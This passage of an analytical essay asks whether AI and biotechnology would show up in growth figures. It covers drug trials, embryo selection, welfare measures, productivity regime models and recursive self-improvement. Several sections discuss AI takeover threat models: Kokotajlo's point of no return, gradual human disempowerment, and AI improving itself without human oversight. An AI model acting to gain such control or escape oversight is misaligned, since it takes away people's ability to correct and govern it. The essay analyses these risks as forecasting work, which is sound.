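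On any narrow definition, biotechnology is still too small to change the growth rate much. If it made up 2 percent of output and grew by 10 percent a year while everything else grew by 2 percent, total growth would be 2.16 percent. In 2009 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, forecast that biotechnology could reach 2.7 percent of its members' output by 2030. Even then, it would be a smaller share of the economy than cotton was in Britain when industrial growth began to accelerate. These figures leave out the value of better health, except where it lets people work more.

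### Which limits computing could remove

A new drug typically takes about five years of laboratory work, followed by ten and a half years of trials and review. If computers eliminated the laboratory stage, the whole process would be about a third shorter, so any larger gain has to come from the trials.

Some trials take years because the disease develops slowly. To show that semaglutide prevents heart attacks and strokes, researchers followed more than 17,000 people for over three years. About 8 percent of those on a placebo had a heart attack, a stroke or a fatal heart problem, compared with 6.5 percent of those on the drug. Computers can help to recruit patients and analyse the results, but researchers still have to wait for enough heart attacks and strokes to occur before they can compare the two groups.

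Regulators sometimes accept an early sign, such as lower blood pressure, in place of the outcome itself. Better models of the body could identify more of these signs, but such signs can be badly misleading. In the 1980s doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting this to prevent deaths. A trial showed that patients on two of the drugs were dying more often than those on a placebo. Researchers have to run long trials comparing an early sign with patients' eventual outcomes before they can trust it.

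The final review takes 1.3 years out of 10.5, so faster approval would help less than people often assume, though regulation also determines how large and how long the trials must be. The pandemic showed that governments can greatly shorten the process when they pay for it and when so many people are catching the disease that trials produce results quickly. Neither condition holds for most diseases. The old rules hardly work for treatments like the one in Philadelphia, because nobody can run a trial on a mutation that only one child has. In late 2025 the FDA's leaders proposed approving such treatments when they target a known cause and have worked in several patients with different mutations.

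Biological complexity is the most important limit, and it is uncertain how much computing can help with it. AI already predicts the shapes of most proteins well, whereas finding a single protein's shape once took months of laboratory work. Predicting what happens when a drug changes one protein in a sick person is much harder, and Scannell points out that the published data are too unreliable to train AI on. Better data would have to come from experiments, which take time and money.

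Companies also have too little reason to produce those data. Once a better disease model has led to a drug that works in people, competitors can see which mechanism to target without having paid for the model. Patents protect new molecules much better. In 2018 about 1,500 cancer drugs were in human trials, even though nearly everyone involved considered the models behind them inadequate. Public funding could correct this, so what looks like a scientific limit partly results from how research is funded.

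### Signs of a break with the incremental pattern

New drugs will keep arriving whether or not biotechnology is speeding up, and some will be impressive. The following changes would be harder to reconcile with slow, incremental progress:

- **Phase II success above 50 percent** across several hundred drugs for common diseases. This would show that researchers had become much better at predicting what works in people. The same rate for rare genetic diseases alone would only continue the trend since 2010.
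- **Drugs per dollar doubling twice within about ten years**, with each drug weighted by the number of patients it helps. The weighting prevents a shift towards rare diseases from looking like progress.
- **A typical time of five years from first human trial to approval**, outside emergencies and without a rise in the number of drugs that regulators later withdraw.
- **Gene editing as a routine service**, in which hospitals adapt an approved method to new mutations and the price falls from millions of dollars to tens of thousands.
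- **A fast-rising share of output on a fixed, narrow definition**, with much of the rise outside medicine.

Phase II success would probably change first among these, since it does not depend on later trials or on how quickly hospitals adopt a treatment. Measuring the change would still take several years, because the trials last more than three years on average and a few dozen results are weak evidence. Most drugs that AI systems design in late 2026 will not finish phase II until the 2030s, which is also when Grinin and his co-authors expect medicine to begin its breakthrough.

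## Transformations that output figures would miss

A medical breakthrough or a shift in who holds power could transform society while growth stays near 2 percent. If the most important changes are of these kinds, steady output figures are weak evidence that little is changing.

### Power can shift before growth does

Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI forecaster who objects to measuring a takeoff by output, thinks the date that matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. This loss would probably happen over a period rather than on a single day.

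More capable AI would cause both faster growth and the loss of control, but perhaps through different abilities and after different delays. Firms have to design and test products, build factories and break into established markets to speed up the world economy. Winning a political struggle may take less time and far fewer machines. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but a political faction could afford one as an adviser. Rival governments might also keep their best systems off the market. Kokotajlo concludes that the point of no return could come years before growth speeds up, though he accepts that it could come afterwards.

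Kokotajlo's main historical example is European conquest. Hernán Cortés took about two years to conquer Mexico. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, so other societies could do little to reverse the outcome. Yet world output seemed to follow its trend since antiquity, and by his reading growth sped up noticeably only around 1850.

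One critic replied that growth in Europe was already unusual by 1700, using population as a rough guide to output:

| Population growth per year | Britain | Spain | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.14 percent | 0.11 percent | 0.09 percent |
| 1500–1700 | 0.39 percent | 0.13 percent | 0.18 percent |
| 1700–1820 | 0.76 percent | 0.28 percent | 0.41 percent |

Kokotajlo answered that world output had grown about as fast in several earlier centuries, so nobody could have been sure of a change before about 1700, when most of the conquest was over. But he agreed that output in the leading countries is a better guide than world output, and that his example was weaker than he had thought.

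The Spanish figures support Kokotajlo more than the British ones do. Spain made many of the early conquests, and its population growth hardly rose until after 1700. An observer would have learned more from Spain's ships and weapons than from its growth. But this is a single example, and Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on such analogies.

He would rather judge a takeoff by whether small failures give warning, whether people take the risks seriously, how varied AI systems are, how many groups control them, and how strange the world has already become. He admits this definition is imprecise but prefers it to an exact measure of the wrong thing. When someone suggested using the share prices of AI companies, he thought they would be a better measure than world output, though still flawed. His argument is a good reason not to be reassured by steady growth, but it isn't evidence that power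 has already shifted.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Kokotajlo mostly had in mind a person or machine that gains control fairly quickly. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control without anyone trying to take it. Their argument has four premises:

- Economies, governments and cultures have served people's interests partly because they needed people to work, fight, pay taxes and create.
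- AI will become able to do most of this, and competition will push firms and states to use it.
- Institutions that need people less will have less reason to respond to them.
- Losing influence in one area makes it harder to keep in the others. A company with no workers can still lobby for favourable laws, for example, and its former workers can no longer strike.

None of this requires a sudden leap in AI. Output could grow faster than ever throughout, because replacing people would often be efficient.

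Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring several things, including labour's share of income, the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, AI's share of widely consumed culture, and its role in writing and applying laws. Only labour's share has a long official record. According to *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), it has fallen about 19 percent in the US since its peak in 1960, but, as with Nordhaus's test, the fall has causes other than AI.

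A technology that lowers labour's share of income could also raise wages. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) calculates the labour share at which wages would be highest in a competitive economy, and finds that the actual share was above that level in all twelve industrialised countries it covers. But if workers own little of the capital, a lower labour share could endanger democratic government. Wages and output could then look healthy while most people's political influence declined.

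The main objection to gradual disempowerment is that people would still own the machines. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that if AI did all the work, wages would disappear but the income would go to owners of capital, who are human. They could have AI systems invest for them, and governments could tax any income that AI systems earned for themselves. A few people would then probably hold most of the power, unless the AI systems failed to serve their owners. The essay also argues that the leaders of a few countries and companies would be unlikely to let themselves lose control if they had honest AI advisers. Because the process is gradual, people could also learn about it as it happened and respond.

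Kulveit replied that ownership depends on a state willing to enforce it, and that formal authority can become empty. For example, Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that collected customs for the king from about the thirteenth century, but the king now has no real say in what it collects or how the government spends the money. Another participant objected that English kings did not lose their power unnoticed, since Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, and James II lost his throne.

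The history of the monarchy suggests that powerful people would notice and resist losing power, which makes it less likely that everyone would be disempowered. This is less reassuring for people without capital or political influence, who would be in much the same position whether machines or a small group of owners made the decisions. The essay accepts that power could become concentrated in such a group.

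Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out conflict. He says they include feedback that makes each problem worse but none that slows it down, and so ignore how people would organise against their society's decline. He also argues that people act on what they expect. Customers who wrongly believe a bank is about to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money, and fear of advanced AI could likewise cause upheaval before the AI exists, which he calls a "social singularity".

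Jedlička's argument makes a smooth decline unlikely, but resistance has often worked because governments and employers needed the people who resisted. If the premises of gradual disempowerment are correct, strikes and refusals to serve will become less effective as AI spreads. Opposition would therefore be most likely to succeed early, when the indicators would be least clear.

### Choosing embryos

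Biotechnology could also change people themselves. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produces several embryos. A laboratory can sequence each one and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait or the risk of a disease.

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated how much parents could raise a child's IQ by choosing the embryo with the highest score. The row of their table for choosing one embryo out of ten gives an average gain of 11.5 points. The calculation resembles the earlier one for choosing among drug candidates:

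expected gain = *m*(10) × 7.5 = 1.54 × 7.5 ≈ 11.5

As before, *m*(10) is the typical lead of the best of ten random draws. The calculation assumes that the predicted IQs of one couple's embryos follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. Because siblings differ less genetically than strangers do, a spread that wide requires a score that explains about half of all variation in IQ. The calculation also assumes that the chosen embryo leads to a birth.

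Real scores are less accurate. Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* used data from 2016 and 2017 to put the upper limit at 9 points for the best of ten embryos. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports that the company Herasight has since introduced a predictor worth 6 to 9 points.

Several companies now sell such screening. According to NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026), Orchid predicts only health risks, Herasight adds height, longevity and IQ, and Nucleus Genomics adds traits such as eye colour and left-handedness. Screening can cost up to $50,000, not including IVF. The companies say they have scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents, leading to dozens and possibly hundreds of births.

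The accuracy of the scores is disputed. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics says the science cannot yet produce reliable estimates, and its former president Susan Klugman warns that parents who select for one trait might unknowingly select for a disease. The companies reply that they have validated their scores carefully. Herasight, in *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening*, says that it is particularly important to test scores on people whose data were not used to build them, and that genetic scores capture only part of a person's risk.

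Even a score that passes this check may work badly for embryos. Differences between strangers partly reflect upbringing and ancestry, which siblings mostly share, so a score that predicts well across a population can predict poorly within a family. Most of the genetic data also come from people of European descent, and the geneticist Alicia Martin told Scientific American that scores transfer poorly to less-studied populations.

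The companies also criticise one another, and Herasight has called Nucleus's predictions misleading and unreliable. *Nucleus Genomics faces criticism as it and other firms promise embryo optimization* (2025) mentions litigation in the industry and disputed allegations that Nucleus used fake reviews. Nobody can yet settle the question of IQ by testing adults, because the first children born after this kind of screening are still young.

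Even accurate selection would take a generation to affect the economy. Suppose 2 percent of births came from selected embryos and each of these children gained 9 IQ points. The average IQ of each year's births would rise by 0.18 points. Thirty years later, the affected age groups would make up less than a quarter of the workforce, so the average IQ of workers would be about 0.04 points higher. During much of the twentieth century, average IQ scores in many countries rose by around 3 points a decade without any selection.

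The effect at the top of the IQ range could be larger. If selected children's scores were spread as widely as everyone else's, they would be about six times as likely as other children to have an IQ above 145. If 2 percent of births involved selection, each age group would have about a tenth more such people. That could matter for research, though a high IQ does not make someone a good scientist. Shulman and Bostrom expected significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years, with larger ones possible if people repeated the selection over several generations.

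### Longer healthy lives

Standard economic theory implies that, once people are rich, they value extra years of life more than extra goods. Jones (2025) illustrates this by asking how large a one-time risk of human extinction from AI people would accept in return for much faster growth. If the benefit of extra spending falls quickly as people get richer, they would accept 2 percent or less. If AI also halved death rates, some of the same people would accept 25 percent. These figures come from a simple model and are not advice about what risks to take, but they show that much of a transformation's value could come from health.

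Halving death rates would lengthen lives by only about eight years, because an adult's yearly risk of dying roughly doubles every eight years. A 70-year-old would have the risk that a 62-year-old has now. Adding several decades would require treatments that slow ageing itself.

The effect on output would depend on when people retired. Suppose everyone lives to 80 and works from 20 to 65, and the number of births never changes. Workers then make up 56 percent of the population. If everyone lived to 100 in good health, the share would change as follows:

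| Retirement age | Workers' share of the population | Output per person |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 45 percent | falls 20 percent |
| 85 | 65 percent | rises 16 percent |

The same medical advance could therefore make the economy look like a failure or a success. Total population would be a quarter larger in both cases. People might also keep property, senior jobs and political office for decades longer, which could slow changes in who holds power.

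These effects would also take decades to appear. If people began a treatment for ageing at 50, relatively few would have died by 65 even without it, so national death rates would change little at first. Researchers could detect slower ageing sooner in a trial, but they would have to rely on early signs, which have sometimes misled doctors.

### What people would pay to stay alive

Output figures also leave out most of the value of free digital goods. In experiments that Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues published in 2019, the typical American wanted about $17,500 a year to give up search engines, but less than $50 a month to give up Facebook. These sums measure the total value of a service, not how fast welfare is growing, so people would presumably also want a great deal to give up a long-established service such as running water.

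Nordhaus asked whether official figures understate productivity. Philip Trammell and Charles Jones (2026) raise the more basic objection that even perfectly measured output can be a poor guide to welfare. In slides for their paper, they imagine an economy that produces only food, with productivity growing 5 percent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, whose productivity grows 1 percent a year. Baumol's cost disease pulls output growth down towards 1 percent, as people who have enough to eat spend more on music. Output would eventually have been far higher without the quartet, but people are better off with it.

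Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that technology could in principle advance many times faster with little change in measured growth.

Trammell and Jones, in *When GDP Misleads* (2026), propose measuring welfare through the value of a statistical life. If people accept $1,000 less in pay to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, they value a statistical life at $10 million. This equals the value of their remaining life divided by the value to them of one more dollar. Interest rates give an estimate of how fast the value of an extra dollar is changing, so

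growth of lifetime welfare = growth of the value of a statistical life + *ρ* − *i*

where *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future and *i* is the interest rate. The formula needs no adjustment for inflation and can capture new products, health, freedom and safety. From 1940 to 2024, the value of a statistical life in the US grew by 6.0 percent a year. With *ρ* at 1 percent and *i* at 4.7 percent, welfare grew by 2.3 percent a year, or about sevenfold in total. A conventional calculation based on consumption gives only about a doubling.

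The results for shorter periods are less convincing:

| Period | Growth of the value of a statistical life | Interest rate | Growth of lifetime welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1950 | 10.6 percent | 1.5 percent | 10.1 percent |
| 1950–1960 | 3.2 percent | 3.1 percent | 1.1 percent |
| 1960–1970 | 11.5 percent | 5.2 percent | 7.4 percent |
| 1970–1980 | 9.6 percent | 7.5 percent | 3.0 percent |
| 1980–2024 | 3.4 percent | 4.9 percent | −0.5 percent |

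Taken literally, these preliminary figures mean that American lives got slightly worse during the age of the personal computer and the internet, but mismatched data are a more likely explanation. The estimates up to 1980 come from a single study of young men, while the one for 2024 is a government figure that does not distinguish by age or sex. In *Utility Growth and the VSL*, Trammell doubts that much can be learned from combining them.

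The choice of interest rate matters even more. Trammell and Jones calculate that welfare has fallen by more than half since 1940 if the correct rate is 4 percentage points above the rate on short-term government debt. Trammell also notes that people may have become more afraid of death for other reasons, such as losing belief in heaven, or may have changed their minds about how dangerous certain jobs are. The method is promising because it includes much that output omits, but it cannot yet show whether computing has brought a hidden transformation.

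Estimates of progress also change when they count people as well as their incomes. Adhami, Bils and colleagues (2025), in *Population and Welfare*, treat additional lives as a benefit in themselves. They estimate that, on average since 1960, 1 percent more people has added as much to welfare as nearly 3 percent more consumption per person. World population growth has slowed by about one percentage point since 1968, so on this measure progress has probably slowed considerably. That conclusion depends on the view that creating more happy lives makes the world better, which philosophers dispute.

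### Signs outside the national accounts

Embryo selection would allow the clearest test, because researchers could compare selected children with their unselected siblings. Political influence is the hardest to measure, since governments can ignore voters for reasons unrelated to technology. The thresholds below are rough, but crossing any of them would be hard to explain by ordinary progress.

| Change | Measurable sign | What ordinary progress would show |
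|---|---|---|
| Control passes to AI systems | A growing share of military, police and budget decisions that no person reviews or can reverse | AI gives advice, and officials continue to overrule it |
| Institutions need people less | Policy follows public opinion less closely as taxes on wages supply less of government revenue | Labour's share may fall, but voters keep their influence |
| Embryo selection | Selected children outscore their siblings by as much as predicted, and make up at least a tenth of births | Much smaller differences, or too few births to affect a generation |
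| Longer healthy life | Death rates between ages 70 and 90 fall 5 percent a year for a decade, with no rise in disability | Declines of about 1 to 2 percent a year |
| Welfare outside output | The value of a statistical life, measured consistently, rises by well over 1.5 percent for each 1 percent rise in income | A rise of between 0.7 and 1.5 percent, as in past studies |

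## How soon a change of trend could be detected

Most of the signs discussed so far are rates of change, which can take years to measure. How long depends on the size of the change, how much the figures normally fluctuate and how much statisticians later revise them.

### Why early data fit several curves

Suppose three quantities start at 1, and each grows by 20 percent a year at first. The first keeps growing at that rate. The second grows hyperbolically, with its growth rate rising fast enough for the quantity to reach infinity in year 50. The third follows an S-shaped curve, growing almost exponentially at first but levelling off at 100.

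| Year | S-shaped | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 7.6 |
| 20 | 29 | 38 | 105 |
| 30 | 72 | 237 | about 4,200 |

After five years the highest value is only 6 percent above the lowest, so modest measurement errors would hide the difference. After ten years the hyperbolic curve has pulled ahead, but the S-shaped curve is still within about 3 percent of the exponential. The growth rate of an S-shaped curve falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling it has reached. At a tenth of the ceiling, the rate has fallen only from 20 percent to about 18 percent, and someone who doesn't already know the ceiling can't work it out from such a small change.

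Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, propose measuring an exponent instead of judging the shape of the curve. If a system's capability is *I*, they ask whether its yearly improvement follows

improvement = *a* × *I*ᵖ

where *a* is a constant and *p* equals 1 plus the *B* of Roodman's model. Growth is therefore exponential if *p* is 1 and hyperbolic if it is higher. Developers could estimate *p* from their own records by checking how much faster improvement gets as capability rises.

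The estimate of *p* would have to be very precise, because in the example above *p* is 1.11 for the hyperbolic curve and 1 for the exponential. It also depends on the scale. An index of AI capability that gains the same number of points every year has a *p* of 0, but the exponential of the same index has a *p* of 1. Jafari and his co-authors fix a standard scale, which makes results comparable but doesn't show that the scale is the right one for predicting economic effects. Economic output at least has a natural unit, though its growth is noisy.

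### How long a rise in growth takes to show

Kahn and Rich, in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, examined US output per hour outside farming from 1947. Annualized growth was above 5 percent or below zero in 43 percent of quarters, and the standard deviation of these quarterly rates was nearly 4 percentage points. If quarters are independent, this implies a standard deviation of about 1.7 points for growth from one calendar year to the next. The calculations below use 1.5 points, so they slightly understate how long it would take to detect a change of trend.

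Suppose we know the old average growth rate exactly, and growth then rises by *d* points. After *n* years, the new average has a standard error of 1.5/√*n*. The rise equals two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously, when

*n* = (2 × 1.5 / *d*)²

For a one-point rise, this gives a wait of nine years. Even then, random variation leaves the measured average below the threshold about half the time. For an 80 percent chance of passing it, the 2 in the formula becomes 2.84, and the wait doubles to about 18 years.

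| Rise in annual growth | Years until it equals two standard errors | Years for an 80 percent chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 36 | 73 |
| 1 point | 9 | 18 |
| 2 points | 2 to 3 | 4 to 5 |
| 10 points | less than 1 | less than 1 |

US productivity growth has been about 0.7 percentage points higher since late 2019 than in the twelve years before. Over nearly seven years, a rise of that size is only 1.2 standard errors, so chance alone would produce one at least as large about one time in nine.

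In practice, detection would take longer because nobody knows the old average exactly. If economists estimate it from only twelve years of data, the nine-year wait to detect a one-point rise becomes 36 years. Business cycles also obscure the trend. Productivity growth usually falls in a recession and jumps at the start of a recovery, so several good years in a row may have a single temporary cause.

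A takeoff would not stop at one point, however. In the earlier example of AI whose value doubles every year, if world growth is about as noisy as US productivity growth, the change in world growth becomes clear in year 10. By then AI accounts for about a twelfth of world output. Economists could therefore confirm a takeoff from the figures within a few years of its first noticeable effect, but they would get almost no warning before it began.

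### Kahn and Rich's model

James Kahn and Robert Rich tried to detect changes of trend sooner by using more than one data series. Their model assumes that US productivity switches between two regimes, one of high growth and one of low growth. In their 2006 estimates, trend growth was 2.9 percent a year in the high-growth regime and 1.3 percent in the low-growth one. The model gives the probability of being in each regime at each date, without fixing the dates of the switches in advance.

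In a technical report, Kahn and Rich found that productivity data alone are not enough to identify a change of regime. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose we start with a 5 percent probability that growth has moved to the higher trend. With the noise assumed above, each year of growth at exactly 2.9 percent multiplies the odds by about 1.8. The probability would reach 90 percent after about nine such years.

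They therefore added hourly pay and consumer spending per hour worked, both adjusted for inflation. Economic theory implies that these follow the same long-run trend as productivity, but their short-run fluctuations partly differ, so a change that appears in all three is more convincing. The model also uses hours worked to allow for the business cycle.

| Change in US productivity growth | Date with hindsight | Recognition |
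|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | 1973 | Economists took many years |
| Acceleration | about 1997 | Clear in the model with data available by 1999 |
| Slowdown | 2004 or early 2005 | Mid-2007, in doubt again after 2009, reaffirmed in 2011 |

Kahn and Rich ran the model for the 1990s on the figures available at the time. The probability of high growth rose distinctly with 1998 data, and with 1999 data it was almost the same as the probability calculated with hindsight. Many economists were still unconvinced then. In 2000, Robert Gordon attributed about half of the acceleration to the business cycle and much of the rest to the information technology industry alone.

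Kahn and Rich designed the model after they knew about the acceleration, so this was not a full test of the method. The model did less well on the next change, which was a better test. In November 2006 they concluded that the productivity trend remained strong, although by their own later dating it had weakened about two years earlier. The model had given a warning from mid-2005, when pay growth looked slow, but the warning disappeared after statisticians revised pay growth upwards.

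Data revisions also changed the model's later results. Kahn and Rich (2011) explain in *The Productivity Slowdown Reaffirmed* that revised figures in mid-2007 lowered estimated productivity growth for the previous three years, and the model suddenly showed a slowdown going back to 2004. A strong recovery in 2009 put this in doubt. In August 2011 another revision lowered estimated growth over three years by more than half a percentage point a year, and the probability of low growth rose from about 40 to 90 percent.

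The model has since moved towards high growth. In the Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025), Kahn, Rich and a co-author put the probability of the high-growth state at 41 percent. With the figures available three months earlier, the model had still pointed to low growth. It changed mainly because a data revision raised annual growth since 2019 by 0.21 percentage points for productivity, 0.28 for consumption and 0.35 for pay. The three economists advised caution because early signs of a new trend had proved false several times, mostly around recessions.

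The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a similar model on one series at a time. With data to the end of 2025, the probability of high growth was 57 percent for labour productivity but only 21 percent for total factor productivity. With data ending in 1997, both probabilities were also rising but inconclusive, and labour productivity's was again higher. The bank's economists saw this similarity as grounds for cautious optimism. But the Cleveland model also gave ambiguous signals in the mid-1980s and early 1990s, and no boom immediately followed, so a resemblance to 1997 is only weak evidence.

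Looking at individual industries could help, because a general-purpose technology should eventually raise productivity in many of them, as electricity did in the 1920s. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that a small set of industries accounted for most of the gains since late 2022. Industries that used more AI grew faster, but this explained little of the overall pickup. Even Erik Brynjolfsson, who believes the benefits of AI have begun to arrive, said confirming a new trend would take several more periods of sustained growth, according to Fortune.

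These models have two limits as tests for a transformation. Their high-growth state is the growth of the 1950s and 1960s and of the internet boom, so even a 100 percent probability of being in that state would be consistent with ordinary progress. Kahn and Rich's version also assumes that pay keeps up with productivity over the long run. If machines raise output while labour's share of income keeps falling, pay will lag behind, and the model could wrongly indicate slow growth.

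### Feedback in AI research

AI research itself might show a change sooner. If AI speeds up AI research enough, progress could keep accelerating even without more researchers or computers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out how strong this feedback would have to be.

Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less computing to train a model of a given ability. More efficient methods lead to more capable AI, which helps researchers find still better methods, but improvements usually get harder to find. If a 1 percent rise in efficiency raises the yearly improvement by more than 1 percent, progress accelerates. If it raises it by less, the growth rate gradually falls toward zero. The condition for acceleration is the same as an exponent *p* above 1, applied to algorithms.

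To compare the condition with data, Cunningham and his co-authors split it into three factors:

return to research × response of research to AI capability × response of capability to better algorithms > 1

- The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. They assume that each triples every year, so this factor is 1.
- The response of capability to better algorithms is about 6.5. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. Multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 points.
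- The response of research to AI capability must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. In other words, each extra point on the index has to make research about 15 percent more productive.

They estimate the actual figure at about 9 percent. Between February 2025 and mid-2026, Anthropic's publicly available models gained 16 points on the index. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's own engineers' estimates of the productivity gain from using these models went from nothing conclusive to a factor of four. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, so the feedback was too weak for progress to accelerate on its own.

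This result could be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. A survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2 to 4 percent per point. But Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold. That would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, so 9 percent would be enough. The average would also not show a recent increase, and they believe the effect has been getting stronger.

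Passing the threshold would not guarantee faster economic growth. AI might improve quickly at tasks that a computer can check, such as making code run faster, without improving as much at most other work. The acceleration could also be brief. If a training process has two necessary parts and AI can improve only one, the other soon limits progress.

Anthropic has published a more direct measure. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, it reported that its AI model, Claude, "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. The company has also reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. The two reports are compatible, because even if Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). To double the speed, Claude would have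 to do half the work instantly.

The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?" (September 2026), he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, AI may be doing more of the routine work without getting much better at the parts that limit how fast research moves.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from laboratories measuring themselves. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led, and the fourfold gain came from a survey of its own staff. A laboratory may want to look fast to investors and safe to regulators, so we cannot be sure which way its figures are biased. Cunningham and his co-authors list data that companies could release, including how their research spending divides between people, experiments and running AI systems. They found no public figures for research spending on running AI systems.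 Outsiders cannot calculate the strength of the feedback without such data, even if companies report that AI is doing more of their research.

### Interest rates and share prices

Investors have a strong incentive to anticipate faster growth, so financial markets could show signs of it before output does. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish made this argument about interest rates, which should rise when people expect to be richer and so save less. In the standard model,

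real interest rate = *ρ* + *γ* × expected growth in consumption

where *ρ* is the discount rate, as before, and *γ* measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as they get richer. If *ρ* is 1 percent and *γ* is 1, expected growth of 2 percent gives a real interest rate of 3 percent, and expected growth of 20 percent gives 21 percent. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have less reason to save, so that belief should raise rates too. Low long-term rates therefore suggest that investors expect neither outcome soon.

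Interest rates are a poor guide to outcomes that investors consider possible but unlikely. Suppose investors see a 10 percent chance of becoming so rich within 30 years that an extra dollar will be worth almost nothing to them. A bond that pays out in 30 years loses at most 10 percent of its price, because in the other 90 percent of cases it is as valuable as before. This raises its yearly return by only about 0.35 percentage points, which ordinary movements in the bond market could easily hide. A 50 percent chance could raise it by up to 2.3 points. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors do not confidently expect a takeoff, but are also consistent with investors seeing a substantial minority chance of one.

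Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied how US bond yields moved around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks, the opposite of what rising growth expectations should cause. In a simple version of the standard model, this means investors either lowered their growth forecasts or thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, had become less likely. However, prices respond to how news compares with expectations, so investors who had hoped for more from a new AI model would lower their forecasts even after an impressive release. The sample is also small, and other news moves bond yields in the same weeks.

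A more basic objection is that the people who set bond prices may not be the ones who get rich. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) describes an economy in which a sudden advance in AI raises total consumption by 50 percent but halves the typical household's share, so that household's consumption falls by 25 percent. Because AI companies do well in that case, households buy their shares as partial insurance. If such an advance has a 1 percent chance each year, AI shares cost about twice as much per dollar of dividends as other shares.

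High prices for AI shares could therefore reflect fear of losing income as well as hope of rapid growth. The same fear would make households save more and push interest rates down, even if total output were about to grow rapidly. AI agents wrote most of Chen's paper from his outline, and he warns that one of its propositions is incorrect as stated. That proposition concerns whether households would block AI development, not share prices. The idea of shares as insurance comes from earlier work, but the paper's numbers are only an illustration.

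Market prices may also adjust late, even if some investors see the change coming. An investor who correctly expects a takeoff in fifteen years may lose money for most of that time, and one who expects extinction could not spend the profits if proved right.

### Five practical tests

Makrehchi proposes five tests of whether AI still follows the pattern of earlier technologies, but none has a numerical threshold.

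| Test | Sign of a break | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Forecastability | Simple models of AI performance suddenly fail across many fields | Smooth acceleration can remain predictable |
| Self-improvement | AI materially improves its own training, evaluation or use without human oversight | Progress can accelerate while people still oversee it |
| Governance | Harm grows faster than oversight | Better reporting also raises the number of known harms |
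| Resource constraints | Computing, energy and data stop limiting progress | Some resource is always scarce |
| Social absorption | AI overwhelms labour markets, education and law within months | The sign comes very late |

The forecastability test is designed to detect a sudden jump, so it could miss a gradual transformation. Von Foerster's population formula worked for more than thirty years, even though it described hyperbolic growth. Accurate forecasts show that a trend has continued, but that trend may still lead to extraordinary change.

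The resource test has a similar weakness, because an economy growing at 20 percent a year would still run short of electricity or chips. The important questions are how quickly people can add more of whatever is scarce and whether AI helps them do so. Cunningham and colleagues include a loop in which more capable AI earns money that pays for more computing. This loop can speed up growth even if computing remains limited throughout.

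The governance test concerns danger more than growth, so it is more relevant to the shifts in power that output figures miss. To use it, someone would have to count harms the same way each year and compare them with the amount of AI use. Otherwise a rise in reported incidents might mean only that more people were using AI or that companies had become more honest.

The self-improvement test is the most promising of the five, because the 15 percent condition shows how to quantify it. It would be more useful if it didn't require AI to work without oversight, because a laboratory could have people approve every experiment and still make progress several times faster than before.

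Under the absorption test, it is evidence of continuity if institutions adapt "within years" and evidence of a break if they are overwhelmed "within months". The Industrial Revolution would have counted as continuity, because its effects on work and law unfolded over decades. A slow takeoff might also count as continuity until its last few years, when output would already be doubling.
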